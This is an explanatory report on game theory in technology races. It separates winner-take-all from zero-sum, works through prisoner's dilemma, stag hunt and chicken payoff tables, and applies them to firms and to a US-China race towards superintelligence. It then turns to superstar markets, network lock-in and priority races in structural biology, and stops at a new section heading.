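# Winner-take-all and win-win dynamics in technology races

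## What zero-sum, positive-sum and winner-take-all mean

A technology race is a contest in which two or more rivals, usually companies or states, each try to develop the same technology first. Companies have raced for patents and new markets, and states have raced for nuclear weapons. Some states now compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A race is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. It is winner-take-all if first place gets all or nearly all of the reward. An outcome is positive-sum, or win-win, if it leaves every party better off than the alternative. Basic game theory shows that a winner-take-all race need not be zero-sum, so rivals in one may still gain by slowing down. Commentators often miss this because they treat the two terms as the same claim.

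Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result depends on the decisions of several parties. *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) dates the field's breakthrough to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Most work on races uses non-cooperative game theory, in which the parties may be able to talk but cannot sign binding contracts.

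### The parts of a game

A game has players, who each choose from a set of options called strategies. Each player also has payoffs, which are numbers that show how it ranks the possible outcomes.

Payoffs reflect how much players like each outcome, so two games with the same prize money can have different payoffs. Bonanno's example is the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot of, in his version, $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who wants only money for herself never does worse by stealing. But if she prefers an even split to taking the whole sum, and would rather the other contestant get the money than nobody, she does better by splitting, whatever the other does.

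Now take two firms, A and B, that are developing the same product. Whichever finishes first will win the whole market, worth $10 million in profit, and the other will get none of it. Each firm can race or hold back, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. If both do the same, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first eight times in ten. Assume that each firm cares only about its own average profit (a firm that valued its first million more than its tenth would weigh these gambles differently), and that racing costs nothing extra. The payoffs, in millions of dollars with A's first, are then:

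| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

The literature commonly labels these payoffs with four letters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. T (temptation) is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, here 8. R (reward) is what each side gets if both hold back, here 5. P (punishment) is what each gets if both race, also 5. S (sucker) is the payoff for holding back while the rival races, here 2. Game theorists usually call holding back "cooperating" and racing "defecting".

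A strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a player more than any other strategy would, no matter what the others do. Racing is strictly dominant for both firms here, because it yields 8 instead of 5 against a restrained rival and 5 instead of 2 against a racing one. When both race, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Bonanno offers "no regret" as one reading of this, meaning that after seeing what the other did, neither player wishes it had chosen differently. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anyone.

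### A fixed total

The payoffs in every cell of the firms' table add up to 10, so whatever one firm gains the other loses. This is strictly a constant-sum game, but subtracting 5 from every payoff makes it zero-sum without changing either firm's preferences. Because the firms are alike and the total is always 10, R and P must both be 5. A promise by both firms to hold back would therefore gain them nothing, since each would earn 5 with or without it.

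The game theorist Robert Aumann defined a strictly competitive game as a two-player game in which, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the reverse preference. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) proved in a very general form that every such game becomes zero-sum once one player's payoffs are suitably rescaled, provided that preferences stay opposed when players can also choose at random among their strategies. These games allow no Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. With three or more players, this conclusion weakens because two of them can still gain together at the expense of a third.

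Such complete opposition is rare. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called it a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and "otherwise not even in war". For him, winning a conflict meant gaining by one's own values, not finishing ahead of the adversary, and a party could do this by bargaining or by avoiding damage to both sides. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that even John Strachey, a Marxist economist of the 1930s and later a defence minister in Britain's Labour government, had not grasped that a single conflict could itself be non-zero-sum until he read the book. Strachey had long known that rivals could have common interests, but had assumed that those interests were separable from the conflict.

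### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose now that racing costs a firm $2 million, for overtime and duplicated equipment. The market is still worth 10, one firm still takes all of it, and the odds of finishing first are as before. Each firm that races simply earns 2 less:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still strictly dominant, since a firm gets 6 instead of 5 if its rival holds back, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival races. But two firms that race end up with 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. A firm that races alone spends 2 to raise its chance of winning by three-tenths, which shifts 3 from its rival to itself. This leaves it 1 better off and its rival 3 worse off. When both race, the shifts cancel, but each firm has still spent 2.

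This ordering, T above R above P above S, defines the prisoner's dilemma. The game is not zero-sum, because the firms' combined profit is 10 if both hold back, 8 if one races and 6 if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, to study conflicts that are not zero-sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to know whether people in such games would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium, and had two colleagues play this one a hundred times. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. The game's name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker later added, in which two prisoners in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

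Mutual restraint is thus a win-win outcome compared with mutual racing, and both firms know it. But an agreement to hold back fails if nobody can enforce it, because each firm gains by breaking it whether it expects its rival to comply or cheat.

An outcome can have a larger total without being a win-win. If A races alone, the firms together earn 8, compared with 6 when both race. But B earns 2 instead of 3, so it would need a payment from A to prefer that outcome.

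Whether a race is zero-sum depends as much on what the players want as on the costs. If each firm cared only about its lead over the other, each would score zero if both raced or both held back, while a lone racer would score 4 and its rival minus 4. The prisoner's dilemma would become a zero-sum game again, even though the profits were the same.

### A game in which both prefer restraint

One more change produces a different kind of game. Suppose that racing means skipping tests, and that a serious accident would damage both firms, whichever of them caused it. This is a shared hazard. Say that it costs each firm 2 on average if either or both of them race:

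| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a firm now does better by holding back too, getting 5 instead of 4. If its rival races, the firm still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Neither strategy is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

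*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains multiple equilibria with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, because neither friend would leave to go to the other shop alone. The theory identifies the stable outcomes but doesn't predict which one the friends will reach. The firms' case is simpler in that they agree on which equilibrium is better.

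Racing could also become so expensive that neither firm would want to race, whatever the other did. If racing cost each racer 4 and there were no shared hazard, a firm would earn 4 by racing and 5 by holding back when its rival held back, and 1 by racing and 2 by holding back when its rival raced. Restraint would then be dominant, so neither firm would need assurance about the other.

### Why winner-take-all settles so little

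All three tables describe the same winner-take-all contest, in which one firm gets the whole market and the other gets none. In the first game, the firms have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy but harms both firms. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable. The games can differ in these ways because "winner-take-all" describes only how the reward is divided, not what the players spend to win it or what damage they do in the process.

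Bonanno gives an example of two office workers, Doug and Ed, who are tied for a best-worker prize. Only one person can receive it, and nobody does if they stay tied. Each can put in normal effort or give up family time to work overtime. Both think the prize is worth the overtime, and both are envious enough to work late just to stop the other from winning. Overtime is therefore the dominant strategy for both, so they stay tied and lose their family time without winning anything. The game, which has one prize and at most one winner, is a prisoner's dilemma partly because both men are envious. If Doug did not mind Ed winning, he would go home whenever he expected Ed to work late, and overtime would no longer be dominant for him.

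Some people arguing about AI also confuse the size of the winner's reward with whether a country does better by racing even when its rival pauses. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, quotes a post by Hunter Ash on why no country can stop: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The essay finds that even with a large prize for the winner, mutual restraint can be stable if the chance of disaster is high enough.

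The loser of a race with a single winner can still gain something. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Exactly one country develops it first, but the other also receives a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology once it exists.

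### The total, the division and what each side believes

To analyze a race, we therefore have to ask separately how large the total payoff is under each combination of the rivals' choices, how the rivals divide it, and what each believes the other will do.

Racing can sometimes increase the total payoff. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each (P) and two safe players earn 1 each (R). If their choices differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 (T) and the safe player 0.6 (S). Unsafe development is dominant, as racing is in a prisoner's dilemma, but here two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones. This ordering is called Deadlock, and within a single round it gives players no reason to regret racing. Over the whole race, however,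 unsafe players each build up their own risk. Leaving that risk aside, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, and two who never do can expect 68. Once the risk can climb above about 13 percent, the safe pair does better, and the race as a whole becomes a social dilemma.

The division of the reward affects how strongly each side is tempted to race. Economists' models often measure it by the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to come first than second. In the firms' prisoner's dilemma the winner's advantage is 10, because the winner gets the whole market and the loser gets nothing. Suppose that the market stays at 10 but the winner gets 6 and the loser 4. Racing still raises a firm's chance of winning by 0.3, but that is now worth only 0.6, against a cost of 2, so each firm does better to hold back whatever the other does. With these odds and costs, racing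 is worthwhile only if the winner's advantage exceeds about 6.7. Roussel and colleagues take a similar approach to two states that must decide whether to race towards AI far beyond human ability. They measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is winner-takes-all, and treat the harm from losing control of the AI as a separate quantity. Even when the winner's advantage is 1, both states in their model prefer to pause if that harm is great enough.

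In the stag hunt, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, but in the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms, A earns 1 more by racing whether or not B races. In the stag hunt, if A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A can expect 5q from holding back and 4q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better only if q is above one half. If A's estimate of q fell from 60 to 40 percent, A would switch from holding back to racing, even if the market, the costs and the hazard stayed the same.

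## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: which game a technology race is

Trust can prevent a race only in some games, and which game a developer faces depends on two comparisons. The first is whether it gains by racing when its rival holds back (T > R). The second is whether it gains by racing when its rival races too (P > S). If it gains in both cases, racing is its dominant strategy.

### Five games and what they predict

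| Game | Order of payoffs | Prediction for a race |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One races and the other gives way |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both hold back, whatever they expect |

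The kind of agreement the two sides need depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side will keep the promise as long as it believes the other is keeping it, so they mainly need evidence of compliance. Neither side wants an agreement in deadlock or needs one in harmony.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. Losing is humiliating, but both drivers would prefer it to a crash. A technology race has this form if two sides racing would create so much danger that, when one races, the other would rather lose than race too. Each side then has a reason to appear committed to racing, because a rival that believes it won't stop will give way. But both may commit to racing before either gives way.

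### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

The 2026 online essay that quoted Hunter Ash on the lack of a pause button contains a simple model of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Two equal rivals each decide whether to build it. If neither does, both get 0. If anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs each side K. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains G and the loser loses G. A lone builder always wins, and two builders have an even chance each. The four payoffs are therefore:

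- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)G − pK
- P = −pK, because an even chance of gaining or losing G averages out to nothing
- S = −(1 − p)G − pK

When p is between 0 and 1, R > P > S, and only T's rank can vary. Racing against a restrained rival is better than showing restraint if (1 − p)G > pK, or equivalently if p < G/(G + K). Below that threshold the order is T, R, P, S, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, R ranks highest and the game is a stag hunt.

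If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good (K = 9G), the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad (K = 99G), the change comes at 1 percent. A government that thought a catastrophe would be only as bad as winning would be good would be in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reached 50 percent.

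The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. A side that is sure its rival will hold back cannot lose the race, so it only has to weigh winning against the risk of catastrophe. Ash's fear of a rival that takes everything affects P and S, the payoffs that apply when the rival is already racing. That fear can be a good reason to distrust a rival, but it cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

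Nobody can measure p, the risk of catastrophe that a racing state runs. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent, citing surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. At 15 percent, the essay's game is a stag hunt if catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

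### How much trust restraint requires

The same payoffs determine how much trust a side needs before restraint becomes its better choice. The calculations from here to the end of the tests below are this report's own unless a source is named.

As with the two firms, let q be one side's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. If the rival does hold back, restraint is better than racing by R − T, which is pK − (1 − p)G. If the rival races, restraint is worse by P − S, which is (1 − p)G. Restraint is the better choice on average if q times the first amount exceeds (1 − q) times the second. This simplifies to

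q > (1 − p)G / (pK).

With K at 9G, the results are:

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just past the threshold, then, a stag hunt is hardly easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. A state that put the risk at 12 percent and thought its rival 75 percent likely to comply would still race. Wagman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without algebra in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She argues that restraint is rational only for a side confident enough that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence between governments that do not trust each other.

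The confidence needed depends heavily on how much a state fears losing. Suppose a state thinks losing the race would be as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 9G in either case. At a risk of 20 percent the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence needed rises from 44 to 80 percent. As the harm from losing grows without limit, the confidence needed approaches 100 percent.

This helps to explain some of the bleakest accounts of the AI race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same phrase and argues that states will rationally dismantle safeguards if they see coming second as infinitely bad. That conclusion follows in the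 essay's game, because a state would then hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. But to hold that view, a state would have to consider losing infinitely worse than a disaster that could kill its whole population.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that a shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options. In the essay's game, this is true only when the rival is racing. The term pK then appears in both P and S, because the rival creates the danger whether or not the other state builds too. If the rival is holding back, a state that builds creates the danger itself, and pK counts fully against building. The argument therefore works for a state that is already sure its rival will build.

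### Testing the assumptions

The essay's rivals are equals. If one would instead win nine times in ten when both build, and K stays at 9G, the threshold remains at 10 percent, because a lone builder still has no competitor. To hold back at a risk of 20 percent, however, the leader must be 59 percent confident that the laggard will do the same, while the laggard need be only 14 percent confident of the leader. The laggard would probably lose a race anyway, so it gives up little by staying out. If the risk is below about 8 percent, the leader prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint and has no interest in an agreement to hold back.

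The essay also gives catastrophe the same probability whether one side builds or both do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) shows how much depends on this assumption. It models recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which then designs a better one. A party that starts the process gains 1, and the process does expected damage r to both parties. If both start it and the damage adds up, each suffers 2r. Starting the process then changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r no matter what the other does, so a stag hunt is impossible. In Conitzer's three examples, the game is a deadlock at r = 1/4, since both parties gain when both go ahead, and a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4. At r = 3/2, restraint is dominant because even a party acting alone loses by going ahead.

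Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, where such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and a second one adds no danger. At r = 3/2 this is a stag hunt, and each party needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hold back before it does the same. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2, and restraint is the dominant strategy when r is above 2.

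Conitzer prefers another story to the stag hunt. Two tenants who like candles share a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. If it is, a single candle will burn it down. A tenant who expects the other to light candles may as well enjoy some too, so lighting them is an equilibrium. Conitzer finds this equilibrium strange, because the natural default is to leave the candles unlit. His best explanation is that the tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles and kept expecting each other to light candles when only large ones were on sale. He suggests that AI developers may similarly expect everyone to push ahead because everyone did so with weaker systems.

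In the essay's model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. This assumes that the race has a finish, which an article on the race metaphor in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, disputes in the case of AI. The space race had a finish, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but AI development just continues. If the loser also builds a system, either system could cause the catastrophe. Suppose that each independently has a probability p of doing so, with K again at 9G. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 percent, but it is now a stag hunt only from 10 to about 11 percent. Above that, restraint is dominant, because the risk added by a second system outweighs its builder's better chance of winning.

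The risk could also be lower with one builder than with two, if having no close rival let a lone builder be more careful. Suppose the risk is 5 percent with one builder and 20 percent with two. Then T is 0.5G, R is 0, S is −1.4G and P is −1.8G, which makes the game chicken. If two builders created a risk of only 10 percent, P would rise to −0.9G and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In both cases mutual restraint is unstable, because each side thinks it could build safely if the other stayed out. Whether restraint can last depends on the risk that a lone builder would run, and the danger of a close race can be a poor guide to that risk.

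Finally, the rivals may disagree about p. If K is 9G and one government puts the risk at 5 percent while the other puts it at 20 percent, racing is the dominant strategy for the more confident government. The worried one would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will expect a race and join in. By their own estimates, both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but one confident government is enough to prevent it.

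### A model in which the leader pauses

In a fuller model, Roussel and colleagues relax the assumption that the rivals are equal, and they find a result that does not appear in any of the five games. Each of two states either races or pauses to make its development as safe as possible. A pausing state can still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard and on how uncertain the technology is. With greater uncertainty, a lead is less decisive and racing helps less.

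Depending on these quantities, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma but is wider, because mutual racing need not be worse for both than a mutual pause.
- In Trust, they face a stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas in the paper's appendix can be applied to a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale) and a capability gap of 0.2. If both states pause, the leader wins 88 percent of the time. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the leader's chance falls to 62 percent and the laggard's rises from 12 to 38 percent. The leader still has good odds without taking any risk of its own, and the laggard has little to lose. The stable outcome is therefore Subversion when C is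 between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win. More trust would not help in this case, because the laggard already knows the leader is pausing and races anyway.

In the essay's model, the leader needed more reassurance. The results differ because a state that holds back in the essay's game gives up any chance of winning, whereas a state that pauses in this model keeps developing, but more slowly. Whether a leader can accept restraint therefore depends on what the restraint involves. A leader would lose its lead under a ban on building superintelligence, but might keep it through a period of extra testing.

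The formulas also show when a mutual pause becomes stable, and when it becomes the only stable outcome. In these examples, the figures are the lowest values of C at which each happens:

| Case | A mutual pause is stable | It is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
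| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues report that greater uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage each make a pause easier to sustain. They also describe Preemption as dominant when states are near parity, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest then. Another article in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because cooperation can bring the technology to both powers at about the same time and preserve the balance between them.

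The figures in the table partly support each side. The leader's temptation to race is greatest at parity, but the laggard's keeps growing as it falls further behind. Because a pause needs both of them, a mutual pause is stable at a much lower C between level rivals than across a gap of 0.2. But when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race between level rivals is also stable, and they will need trust to avoid it. At a gap of 0.2, no value of C makes both outcomes stable.

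Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are raising their estimates of C. They cite an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. But the thresholds rise with W, and some leaders now describe the prize as enormous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's declaration of September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If governments raise their estimates of both C and W, a pause may be no more likely.

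The model has other limits, most of which its authors list. The two states agree on the value of C and choose only once, and the game ends when one of them develops superintelligence. Each state acts as a single player, although a president facing an election may not want what the country needs in the long term. The authors expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. Pausing is also perfectly safe in the model. If careful development still carried some risk, restraint would be worth less than these figures imply.

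### The case that racing is dominant

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, dismisses a safety treaty between the United States and China as "fanciful". He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that a lead of even a few months could be decisive. A state that secretly broke the treaty would gain complete dominance, so such a "breakout" would be too tempting for the treaty to last.

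He supports this by contrasting two situations in nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither side could overwhelm the other by cheating and building more, so the agreements were stable. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because whoever rebuilt them first would dominate everyone else. In his view, an agreement not to build superintelligence resembles the world with no nuclear weapons.

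Aschenbrenner also doubts that fear of catastrophe will keep governments from racing. He argues that governments that understood AI well enough to take its dangers seriously would also understand what they stood to gain by getting it first. This is a good objection to the essay's model, because the model's threshold depends only on the ratio of K to G. A discovery that doubled both would leave the game unchanged.

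Aschenbrenner takes the dangers seriously. He wants the United States to build a lead of perhaps two years, use part of it for safety work, and offer China a deal once the outcome is clear. In the terms used here, he is claiming that p is much lower for a builder far ahead of its rivals than for two builders in a close race. The example with risks of 5 and 20 percent shows how this belief keeps T above R. But China could follow the same advice. If both governments try to secure a safe lead, neither may get one, and Aschenbrenner expects a close race to leave no margin for caution.

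### The case that it is a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state cannot gain the decisive advantage without the danger. To outclass every other military, an AI system would have to improve so fast that its makers had little time to work out how to control it. A rival that foresaw this advantage would have reason to attack the project or steal its results. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have power over their own country as well as others, which would make a coup more likely. On this view, a larger G brings a larger p, and even a state racing alone does worse than it would under mutual restraint. They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

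A trust dilemma can still end in a race, as their own example shows. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. It therefore builds, because a 10 percent chance of ruin is better than a 20 percent chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

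Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about how much trust is necessary. They argue that the more valuable mutual restraint is compared with mutual racing, the less confident a state must be that its rival will cooperate, so inspection need not be perfect. In their example, each side gets 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (These values assume that their table lists the column player's payoff first; in the usual order, the numbers describe a harmony game.) With these payoffs, a state needs only 11 percent confidence in its rival. But if racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, it would need 91 percent, even though the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing would be unchanged. So for a little trust to be enough, a mutual race must be much worse than mutual restraint, and the temptation to race alone must also be small.

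Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, takes a more conditional position than this camp, although some writers, such as Roussel and colleagues, place Young in it. Young warns that without intervention the development of human-level AI may become a prisoner's dilemma, then sets out conditions under which developers who meet repeatedly could sustain cooperation. The gains from a shared pool of knowledge must outweigh what a developer could get by working alone, audits must be affordable, and penalties for cheating must be credible. The proof is only a sketch and relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, but the audits in the model miss a fifth of cheats. The paper mostly offers a plan for changing the game, and it supports no strong claim about which game developers are in now.

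Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that rules can constrain the development of such systems in ways outsiders can verify and audit. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough the other will also hold back, so the first conclusion depends on something like this verification.

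Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also see the global competition over AI as a stag hunt, but they consider a wider set of choices. Among other benefits, they want the two powers to cooperate to prevent mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in a conflict or an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other's threat. Two states could do this while still racing to build better systems, so evidence that preventing accidents is a stag hunt is not evidence that the race to superintelligence is one.

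Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if a state built superintelligence while its rival held back. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a comfortable lead could manage the danger, which would make racing attractive even against a restrained rival. Katzke and Futerman think the speed needed for a decisive lead would make the system hard to control. No race so far has tested either belief.

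If Katzke and Futerman are right, China's current behavior is important evidence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. China's apparent restraint is a strong reason for the United States to hold back in a stag hunt, because an American rush could persuade China to start the race that the Americans had feared. It would not be a reason in a prisoner's dilemma, since the United States would do better to race whatever China did.

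## Why coming first can be worth so much more than coming second

In the games above, the winner's advantage was just a number. In a real race, it depends on what turns a small lead into a large reward. That could be a market in which everyone buys the best product, a network that users find hard to leave, a legal right, research that makes further research faster, or military power. Each works only under certain conditions, and AI in 2026 meets some of those conditions better than others.

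### One best seller

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how slight differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. For this to happen, buyers must regard a worse performance as a poor substitute for a better one, and a seller must be able to serve many more buyers at little extra cost. A singer, for example, does the same work to make a recording for a thousand listeners as for a million. In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued that such markets had spread well beyond sport and entertainment, as cheaper communication let the best sellers reach more buyers.

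Suppose two companies, A and B, sell competing programs that cost nothing to copy, and each of a million buyers values A's at $11 and B's at $10. Even if B cuts its price to almost nothing, A can charge just under $1 and win every sale with a product that is only 10 percent better. But A earns only about $1 million, because B's program limits what A can charge. If buyers valued B's program at only $2, A could earn about $9 million. A company can therefore take a whole market without making much money from it, and how much it makes depends on how far behind the next-best product is.

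The leader's advantage shrinks if the leader can't serve everyone. A surgeon has only so many hours, and an AI company has only so many chips to run its models on. It also shrinks if buyers want different things, or if many of them would rather pay less for something good enough.

### Networks that users find hard to leave

Some products, such as telephones, become more useful as more people use them. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analyzed competition between such products in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Buyers choose partly by guessing which network will be the largest, so a firm can win because everyone expects it to. This advantage depends on the networks being incompatible. If customers of one telephone company can call customers of another, nobody needs to join the biggest company. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose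 compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favor it.

W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that chance can decide which technology wins. In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Suppose half prefer A and half prefer B, this preference is worth 5 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first, everyone chooses their favorite. But once A happens to be more than 5 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and from then on A's lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in. The winning technology may not be the one that would have served people best. If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value, both would survive.

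Lock-in looks weak in the market for AI models, because a business can often send the same request to another company's model. On OpenRouter, an online service that offers models from many companies, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on November 30, 2026, for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers can probably switch more easily than most, and one day's spending there is weak evidence about the whole market.

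### Patents and scientific credit

Patent law gives one inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, so a rival that finishes a week later may have nothing it can legally sell. The advantage is smaller if the rival can achieve the same result by another method, or can learn from the published invention and improve on it.

Scientists also race to be first, although no patent office awards them the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what scientists lose by coming second. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which hides each deposit until about the time the paper appears. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which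 a team had deposited a structure before a competitor's version of it became public. These races involved about 5 percent of all projects.

These near-ties make a good test because the losing team had already finished its work when its rival published. Any later difference in how the two teams fared should mostly reflect the reward for being first. Stronger teams might have won more often, but Hill and Stein found the winners hard to predict and adjusted for the differences they could observe.

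The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations, which left them with 44 percent of the pair's total. They were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Most of the loss came from the choice of journal, and after Hill and Stein accounted for it, the difference in citations was only 4 percent. Papers released within a month of each other received equal citations, but a paper released eight months after its rival received about half as many.

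Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists to imagine that they had finished a promising project and lost the race to a paper in *Science*. The 822 who took part expected to lose far more than the losers in the data had:

| | Biologists' estimate | All races in the data | Races most like the imagined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the losing paper is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
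| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The biologists' estimate of the citation loss was therefore nearly three times the figure for all races. They may have understood being beaten more broadly than Hill and Stein, who counted only teams working on nearly identical structures. That could explain part of the gap in the first row, but it is harder to see how it would explain the biologists' pessimism about citations.

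Scientists who lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34 percent fewer. Reputation sometimes mattered more than priority, since a little-known team that beat a prominent one received only 46 percent of the citations. Teams that lost before finishing could still learn from the winner. They took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after depositing, often used a technique that relies on an existing structure, and broadened their papers to explain what the protein does.

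In this field the winning paper got 56 percent of the citations, although theorists had often assumed that the winner of a research race gets everything. Coming second may be worth more in science than in most races, because a second result can confirm the first.

### Research that speeds up research

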